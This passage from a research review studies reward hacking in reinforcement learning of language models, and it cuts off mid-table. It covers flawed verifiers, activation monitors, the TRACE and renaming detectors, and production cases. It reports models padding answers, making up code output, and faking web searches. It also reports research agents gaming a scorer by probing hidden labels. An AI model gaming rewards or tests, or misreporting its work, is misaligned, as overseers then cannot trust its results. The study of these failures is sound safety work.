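| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

Apart from removing the loophole, GRIFT's selection gave the best result on every task. It beat TRACE by only about nine questions out of 440 on mathematics and seven out of 230 on logic, but by about 21 out of 271 on code.

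### Monitors that learn from a model trained to hack

A developer who knows what kind of hacking to expect can train a model to do it and use that model's activations as examples of that hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit how a task is scored.

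They passed activations from the last four layers through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses them as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell the two copies apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' outputs over the tokens and layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

The test used new copies whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples. The monitor's F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the responses. On the copies trained only on ordinary instructions, the monitor and GPT-4o agreed completely. Researchers can also track the score as the model writes. In the Llama model it was highest early in the reasoning, while in the Qwen model it rose towards the end.

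These results do not show that the monitor detects hacking. Its training labels recorded which copy wrote each response, not whether the response was a hack, so it could have learned any difference between the two copies, including writing style. The average score rose with the share of hacking data in training, but a monitor that had learned style would probably show the same trend. Wilhelm and colleagues did not compare the monitor with another detector, and GPT-4o's judgements are not gold labels.

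### Most flags can be false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if bad responses are rare. If 1% of 10,000 responses are bad, a detector that flags 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones will flag 80 bad responses and 990 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Good (9,900) | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flags (about 7.5%) are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be correct.

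AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common bad responses are. If the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUROC of about 0.93, close to the best result Johnston and colleagues got on Mistral. With an AUROC of 0.79, their best on Llama, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would catch only 44% of the bad responses, and about 4% of the responses it flagged would be bad.

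Such a detector can still reduce the number of gold labels needed to find bad responses. Labelling the 1,070 flagged responses would find 80 bad ones, while labelling 1,070 at random would find about 11. Discarding every flagged response without checking would throw away 990 good ones. A larger share of the flags are correct when bad responses are more common. If 20% of responses were bad, two thirds of the flags would be correct.

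Requiring a second detector to agree would help if the two made unrelated mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first, they would agree on flagging 64 bad responses and 99 good ones, so 39% of the flagged responses would be bad. A second detector that used the same activations would probably help much less.

### Hard questions also look unusual

Trusted examples tend to be easy, because those are the ones people can check. A model may handle a hard question honestly and still produce activations unlike any in the trusted set, because the question is longer, covers a less familiar topic or requires more steps.

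This makes it difficult to choose a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it to flag a fixed share of trusted examples, such as 5%. In the example with two activations, that threshold is a distance of about 2.4. Suppose that honest answers to hard questions have distances between 3 and 5, and dishonest ones have distances above 5. The AUROC on hard questions is 1, but the detector flags all the honest answers along with the dishonest ones. Mallen and colleagues, who compared hard questions only with other hard questions, acknowledge that choosing a threshold could be a problem in practice.

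The trusted and new examples can also differ in ways unrelated to difficulty. On one of Johnston and colleagues' science tasks, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. An honest "false" was therefore unusual, which may be part of the reason that detectors averaged only 0.52 on Mistral for this task. Keenan and colleagues' other suggestion, adjusting the threshold to recent scores, would allow for a general shift like this, but it could also hide a rise in scores caused by the model cheating more often. It would be safer to set the threshold using a small sample of hard examples with gold labels.

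### Errors in the trusted set look normal

If the trusted set contains the mistake the developer is looking for, the detector learns to treat it as normal. In the example with two activations, the point (1, −1) had a distance of 4.5. If 5% of the trusted examples were at that point, its distance would fall to 3.1. If 20% were, it would fall to 1.8, and the harmless example at (2, 2) would look more unusual than (1, −1).

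Keenan and colleagues measured this effect on an image classifier with a backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. When those trusted images contained a different trigger, the AUROC stayed at 0.997. A contaminated trusted set mainly hides the error it contains, so a developer could get excellent results when testing a detector on other planted errors and still miss the one in the trusted set.

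Checking the trusted answers against gold labels does not fully solve this, because a faulty method often gives the right answer. In the example of the thousand questions, Student A always gives its supervisor's answer and is right on 800 of them. A developer could verify those 800 and use them as the trusted set, but if the student reaches its 200 wrong answers in the same way, they will not look unusual. Detectors can catch the Alice and Bob models because those models switch between two methods and the trusted examples show only one, whereas a student that has learned only its supervisor's method uses it for every answer.

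## Reinforcement learning experiments with deliberately flawed checkers

Researchers can watch a student pick up its supervisor's mistakes if they choose a task where a program can compute the right answer. They train the student with a verifier they have damaged in a known way. They also score its answers with an exact verifier, but the student never receives those scores. The gap between the two scores measures how far the reward has drifted from real quality at every step. The exact scores serve as gold labels, which ordinary training logs lack. Moya and colleagues proved that without such labels, no monitor can be sure of finding errors the verifier accepted.

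### Explaining why a request was blocked

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used this design on a task where the answer is an explanation. A security policy allows or blocks an AI agent's requests to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. The student sees the request, the policy and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

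There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find every *minimal sufficient reason*. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any feature is removed. The true score of an explanation combines two quantities into an F1 score:

- Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason.
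- Recall is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

The score also includes penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from the experiment cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375 = 0.55. The damaged verifier in that run scored it 1.00.

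Arunkumar and colleagues built seven damaged verifiers, each with a flaw that real verifiers can have:

- The *outcome-only* verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The *sufficiency* verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and does not penalise irrelevant ones.
- The *recall-only* verifier leaves precision out of the score.
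- The *noisy* verifier randomly miscounts which features the explanation cites.
- The *coarse* verifier cannot distinguish between related features.
- The *stale* verifier uses a version of the policy with one rule missing.
- The *judge* uses a language model to decide which features the explanation cites.

### Auditing the verifier before training

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the verifiers on explanations whose quality they controlled. Some cited exactly the right features, while others cited half of them, every feature, or only irrelevant ones. For pairs of explanations with different true scores, the researchers measured the *selection error*, which is how often the verifier scores the worse explanation higher. A tie counts as half an error.

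Suppose a decision has one minimal sufficient reason, consisting of four features. An explanation that cites exactly those four has a true score of 1. One that cites only two of them scores 0.67, and one that cites all ten features scores 0.57. The sufficiency verifier gives full marks to the four-feature and ten-feature explanations, and a lower score to the two-feature one. It therefore ties the four-feature and ten-feature explanations, reverses the order of the two-feature and ten-feature ones, and ranks the four-feature and two-feature ones correctly, for a selection error of (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

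The *sign of the gap* is positive for an optimistic verifier, whose scores are too high on average, and negative for a pessimistic one, whose scores are too low. A verifier can have a large gap and no selection error, for example if it subtracts 0.2 from every score. That would do little harm in RLVR, where only score differences between answers to the same question matter.

The table shows the audit results next to the true scores of 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 students after 150 training steps. All the students started at 0.731, and all scores come from 96 test cases on policies not used in training. Where there are two scores, they come from separate runs.

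| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy (15% of features) | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

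The audit figures here come from a second audit, which used the training policies and was done after these runs. The audit before training used a single policy and gave similar figures, 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier.

### Padding, silence and noise

In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the measured reward on the test cases reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The student had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The recall-only verifier, which also ignores irrelevant features, led to the same padding, with a measured reward of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

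Counting the cited features would have revealed the problem without any gold labels, but the developer would have needed to know to count them. The padded explanations were not longer than the others, so tracking length would have missed them.

The outcome-only verifier soon gave every explanation full marks because they all stated the right decision. When the rewards are identical, no explanation has an advantage over the others and the student learns nothing, which happened in 137 of the 150 steps. A developer who saw only a reward of 1.000 might have concluded that the student had mastered the task.

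"Dilution", Arunkumar and colleagues' term for the effect of noise, is too mild for the higher noise levels. When the verifier miscounted 5% of features, the student reached 0.821, close to the result with exact rewards. At 15%, the verifier miscounted at least one feature in about 80% of explanations, and the student ended below its starting score. At 30%, the student ended at 0.641, about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. But the noisy verifier's scores were lower than the true ones, so its reward did not overstate the student's performance.

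The noise did far more damage under less stable training settings. With a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of each update, the 15% run's true score fell to about 0.08, although that figure comes from only eight test cases.

Arunkumar and colleagues then fitted a formula to the 13 runs with damaged verifiers:

loss of true score ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

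The loss is measured relative to the students given exact rewards. The coefficient β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss of 0.16. The formula was derived from these runs, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it would predict others.

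### What a second implementation reproduced

The researchers rewrote the training program in different software and tried eight configurations of Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The sufficiency verifier increased padding and lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, and the drop in score was more than two standard errors in seven of them. The stale and coarse verifiers again did little harm. For the same selection error, optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones.

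The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused an average loss of 0.22 in the original runs, but losses of between 0.02 and 0.10 in the new ones. In one case the formula predicted a loss of 0.31 and the actual loss was 0.08. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trainable weights, the numerical precision or the length of training could explain the difference, and none did. Such an audit can therefore identify a risky verifier but cannot yet predict how much damage it will do.

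The harm also depended on the starting model. The flawed verifier barely hurt Phi at first (0.017), but it did more damage (0.087) when Phi had more fine-tuning on the task before reinforcement learning. A student may need some competence at the task before it can exploit a flaw.

The student's padding carried over to five real security policies it had never seen. The student cited 96.5% of the relevant features, but only 70% of the features it cited were relevant. Its overall F1 of 0.779 was still the highest of the six models tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the padding. Training on real policies was uninformative because the task was too easy. Even the exact verifier gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps.

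### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues used a simpler task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers, with yes/no rewards. They trained two models for up to 500 steps on verifiers with different flaws, then measured how often a single answer was right.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
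| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. Random errors and wrongly rejected answers mostly *delayed* learning. When the verifier accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then reached a *plateau* well below the result with an exact verifier. When it accepted the word "python", accuracy *collapsed*, leaving both models far worse than before training.

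The two words produced different outcomes because of what the students wrote around them. The students earned the "Certainly" reward by opening with that word, and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. They earned the "python" reward by writing code that they could not run, and they made up its output.

The researchers measured this difference with the *conditional advantage*. They sampled answers from the untrained model, calculated each answer's advantage using the exact verifier, and averaged it over the answers that contained the trigger. A positive value means that answers containing the trigger tend to be better than the others. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word triggers, including these four:

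| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers that went with good answers usually spread and produced a plateau. Triggers that went with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. When the trigger was "reason step by", the student ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Before training, a developer could use a modest sample of gold-labelled answers to estimate how common a trigger is and how strongly it goes with good or bad answers, but only if somebody already suspects the flaw.

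The verifier's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low, accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted both. But it did more damage, probably because it taught the student to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A verifier that rejected every answer in English rejected nearly all correct answers at first, yet the students still learned. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

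Using the exact verifier on some training steps also helped. When it was used on one step in ten, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the students kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer and gave no learning signal, so the students learned only from the exact one. Moya and colleagues' audit correction also adds gold labels during training, but uses them to push the student away from the accepted errors.

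### Whether a student can find and repeat an error

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the student can find and reproduce it. This explains some results that seem to conflict. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used programming tests that naturally let some wrong solutions through. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. The reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the students apparently did not learn to exploit the leaks. In another study, the verifier was a language model that approved empty phrases that sounded like the start of an argument. The student learned to produce such phrases, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

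Checker errors can harm training even when the model cannot trigger them at will. One study used the model's own mistakes as the wrong reference answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt that improvement on a benchmark shows a verifier works. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why. The model may have seen the benchmark before, or training may have strengthened useful habits it already had. Models from other families gained little or got worse. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control when testing a verifier.

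Developers can look for exploitable errors before training by feeding a verifier many altered or malformed answers and checking which ones it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies this technique, called fuzzing, to verifiers for code and for calls to external tools. One flaw it tests for is accepting a program's printed output as proof that the program works. Fuzzing can find errors in a verifier, but whether a student will encounter them depends on what that student tends to write.

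### Cutting the reasoning short

Nobody can list every flaw in advance, so researchers have also looked for signs of exploitation in a student's behavior. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which relies on loopholes taking less work than the task. It cuts off a student's written reasoning at several points and records how often an immediate answer earns the reward. Gradient fingerprints later outperformed TRACE on logic and code.

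Suppose TRACE cuts off the reasoning after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length. A student using a leaked answer might pass 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100% of the time, for an average of 94%. A student that needs its reasoning might pass 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the time, for an average of 36%. TRACE scores each response by the area under the curve of these pass rates, which is close to their average, and flags the response if its score is above the average score for the model before reinforcement learning. It uses only the flawed verifier's rewards, so it works without gold labels.

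In one experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. The students learned to reason normally and add a minus sign at the end. A language model that read the reasoning had little chance of detecting this, but TRACE could, because the students also gave negative answers when cut off early. When the loophole was a leaked answer disguised as a problem number, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the model that read the reasoning. On code with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model scored less than 0.1.

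TRACE has several weak points:

- If the model already exploits the loophole before reinforcement learning, the threshold is too high.
- A student that writes more reasoning than it needs on easy questions looks as if it is cheating.
- On multiple-choice questions, a student may guess from the options and write its reasoning afterwards.
- If developers penalise high scores during training, the student may learn to produce the rewarded answer only at the end. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

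The method is better at finding shortcuts than copied misconceptions. A student that has learned a wrong formula from its supervisor may need all of its reasoning to reach the wrong answer, and its curve would then look like an honest student's.

### Changing the names in a problem

Another test changes a problem in a way that should not affect the solution. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only that the rule gives the right direction for the listed trains, so a model can pass by writing "train 0 goes east" and so on for each eastbound train.

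Helff and colleagues ran each model's answer through the verifier a second time after renaming the trains and cars. An answer that only lists names fails this second check, while a real rule about colours still passes. The test needs only one answer from the model and no access to its weights or reasoning, so it works on commercial models. The table shows results for some of the models, each tested on 1,000 problems, including 250 in the hardest group.

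| Model | Hardest problems solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in all 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Only models trained with RLVR used shortcuts, and not all of them did. However, Helff and colleagues had to guess how the commercial models were trained. The two OLMo models are a better comparison because the newer one had the same kind of training for longer. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, and GPT-5 mini used none at low reasoning effort.

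The strongest evidence comes from two training runs that started from the same 7B OLMo model and differed only in the verifier. With the usual verifier, the rewards before and after renaming the trains began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With a verifier that renamed the trains first, the gap stayed close to zero. Renaming can therefore be used in the reward as well as to test a model.

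Renaming works because the researchers know that names are irrelevant to the task, which the original verifier does not check. It catches only answers that depend on the names. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its colours and lengths would still pass, even though it might be no more general than a list.

### Judges with planted biases

Essays and medical advice have no exact verifier, so researchers have to approximate one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model's rubric score and add a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contains a chosen feature. The original score serves as the reference. The judge has biases of its own, so this score is not a gold label, but any growth in the bonus must come from the planted bias.

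They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical), with four possible bonuses on each. The student learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows when this began, along with an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
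|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings and kind closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both datasets, students found a bonus sooner when its feature tended to appear in good responses. This result comes from only six runs, but it fits Egashira and colleagues' finding with conditional advantage that students picked up a flaw more readily when it came with good answers. Such a flaw is also harder to notice early on. The other two students might have found their bonuses with more training, so several hundred steps without a student exploiting a flaw is only weak evidence that it won't do so later.

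The damage did not always appear on general benchmarks. The score of the VerInstruct student that learned to praise itself fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test with strict scoring, but barely changed on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chatbot answers (10.3 to 10.5).

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total reward, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down when the increase began. Its estimates of that starting point were off by 20 steps on average over the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing one of them the reward did not help. A stock phrase looks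 harmless in one response, and the problem becomes apparent only as the phrase spreads. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about ordinary style changes.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used small models, short tasks and flaws that the researchers had made easy to recognise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Some central results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no experiments that used flawed verifiers to train agents on long tasks.

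The general patterns have been more consistent across experiments than the exact numbers. Egashira and colleagues saw the same delays, plateaus and collapse in a 32B OLMo model, and the shortcuts in GPT-5 mini and nano came from commercial training that Helff and colleagues did not control. But the damage from the sufficiency verifier changed by a factor of two or more when Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote their own software for the same 4B model. There is little reason to expect such figures to apply to a much larger model.

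Greater ability could make a model more or less likely to exploit a flawed checker. Phi exploited the sufficiency verifier only after it had improved at the task, whereas GPT-5 used far fewer shortcuts than its smaller versions, perhaps because it could solve more of the problems without them. Testing a checker on a different model first can therefore be misleading. When Egashira and colleagues tried the "python" verifier on a small instruction-tuned Qwen model, the model never wrote "python" and learned normally. A developer who had tested the verifier only on that model would have approved it, although it ruined both models in the main experiment.

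## What developers have reported from production training

Developers of commercial models have published a few accounts of flawed training signals that, unlike the damaged verifiers, nobody had planted.

### Thumbs up for agreement

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

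Before launch, offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the evaluation and A/B test results, and it decided to launch based on the results.

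The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured the same thing as the training reward. According to OpenAI, these tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in the test too, just as a student that copies its supervisor does well on the supervisor's held-out labels. The testers applied a different standard, which may be why they noticed that something was off.

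The problem appeared in ordinary use within days, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

The cause of the sycophancy is less certain than the timeline. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI did not report a training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, so readers cannot tell from its account how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

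### The goblins

OpenAI took months to trace another habit to its source. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the change did not show up as a drop in an evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the word to be included. The increase did not look alarming at the time.

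Creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Responses in the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with the roughly half expected if the words had made no difference. This comparison needs no gold labels, but someone has to suspect the feature first. In this case, that happened partly because one researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins.

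The habit also spread beyond the setting where training had rewarded it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. This probably happened in part because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words.

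Goblins are harmless and easy to spot, but a wrong coding convention could spread the same way, and employees would be much less likely to notice it.

### Calculator hacking

In a more serious case, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The explanation is second-hand and comes from Jayjader, a commenter on an online forum, who quotes OpenAI as blaming a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. According to the quoted passage, this behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deception at deployment.

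In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked whether OpenAI could have caught calculator hacking earlier. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed its last response, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated audit then searched the replacements for new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have found calculator hacking before release, but this is a retrospective result for a single, fairly common behaviour.

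The method was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

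Even at a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses, a developer would need about 8,500 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A model has to label that many responses, as one did here, so the labels are not gold labels.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to tell that they are being tested, which they often can with ordinary tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified 99 to 100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of the simulated conversations and about 5% of the real ones.

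### Broken tool calls

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how users respond to it and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two faults in the reward.

Composer edits files and runs commands through tool calls. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Penalties made failed attempts less likely but didn't apply to the discarded examples, so invalid calls could become more likely without being rewarded. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

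The other fault arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, and it began to do this too often. The team noticed this through monitoring, which included tracking the share of responses that contained edits, and changed the reward. A drop in that share doesn't prove a fault, because a more careful model would also ask more questions. Jackson and colleagues do not report how they discovered the broken calls or how long either fault lasted.

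They argue that such tricks are less likely to work in real use, because users with work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. But this depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in the GPT-4o case the flawed reward came from the users themselves.

Software can also reward malformed calls by accident. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B coding model with software that repaired some malformed calls before running them, so the model could earn full reward for badly formatted output. On a test pool of 160 tasks, the success rate rose to 74.5%, then began to collapse on the 42nd pass through the data. The reward curve had not shown the fault for most of the run. After the researchers added a check on the raw text, the success rate no longer collapsed.

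### Errors that leave no visible trace

The developers chose which of these cases to publish and described them from their own records. Someone reading the conversations can see flattery, goblins, fake searches and missing edits, but not a misconception that the model shares with its raters. Developers can't report a misconception they never find. The published cases therefore don't show how often production models copy their supervisors' mistakes, or what share of those copied mistakes developers catch.

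The accounts from OpenAI and Cursor are also weak evidence about causes, because none includes a matched training run without the faulty reward. The goblin investigation comes closest, because OpenAI compared rewards for outputs on the same task. OpenAI still relied on when and where the habit appeared to infer how it spread.

### A method that failed to transfer

Anthropic has reported a more controlled test of training on weak labels, which began with small open models and ended with a production one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. A 0.5B Qwen model supervised a 4B one on predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after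 five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods use the student's activations or its loss on each example to decide how far to trust the weak labels:

| Method | What it uses to judge a weak label | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Agreement with a label-free probe | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Both models' confidence and whether they agree | 0.78 |
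| Overlap density | Labels of examples with similar activations, among other signals | 0.75 |
| Epiplexity | How far the loss on the example falls during training | 0.62 |

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating.

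New datasets gave a better test of the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses are more helpful. The method corrects weak labels using the strong model's own preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and the model's preferences on the production data were too slight to help much. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences badly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B.

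Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the method as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production. One unsuccessful trial is too little to show that such methods fail on large models, but it does show that a high PGR on small models is a poor predictor of a gain in production.

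In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 agents devise safety training for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Their training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents optimised benchmark scores, so this result does not show whether a student can learn from a weak supervisor without copying its errors. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

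### How often tests reward wrong code

Error rates in real training data are easiest to measure for code, because auditors can run a suspicious program next to the reference solution. The results depend heavily on what the auditors count.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) lowered the estimated share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept an incorrect patch from 28.5% to 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to pass the tests for 49 tasks without fixing the problem, and appeared to succeed on 14. On three of those, the only patches that passed were the correct fix, so the count fell to 11. The table also shows results for a stronger attacker, averaged over three runs.

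| Share of the 49 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some attacking patch passes the tests | 28.6% | 65.3% |
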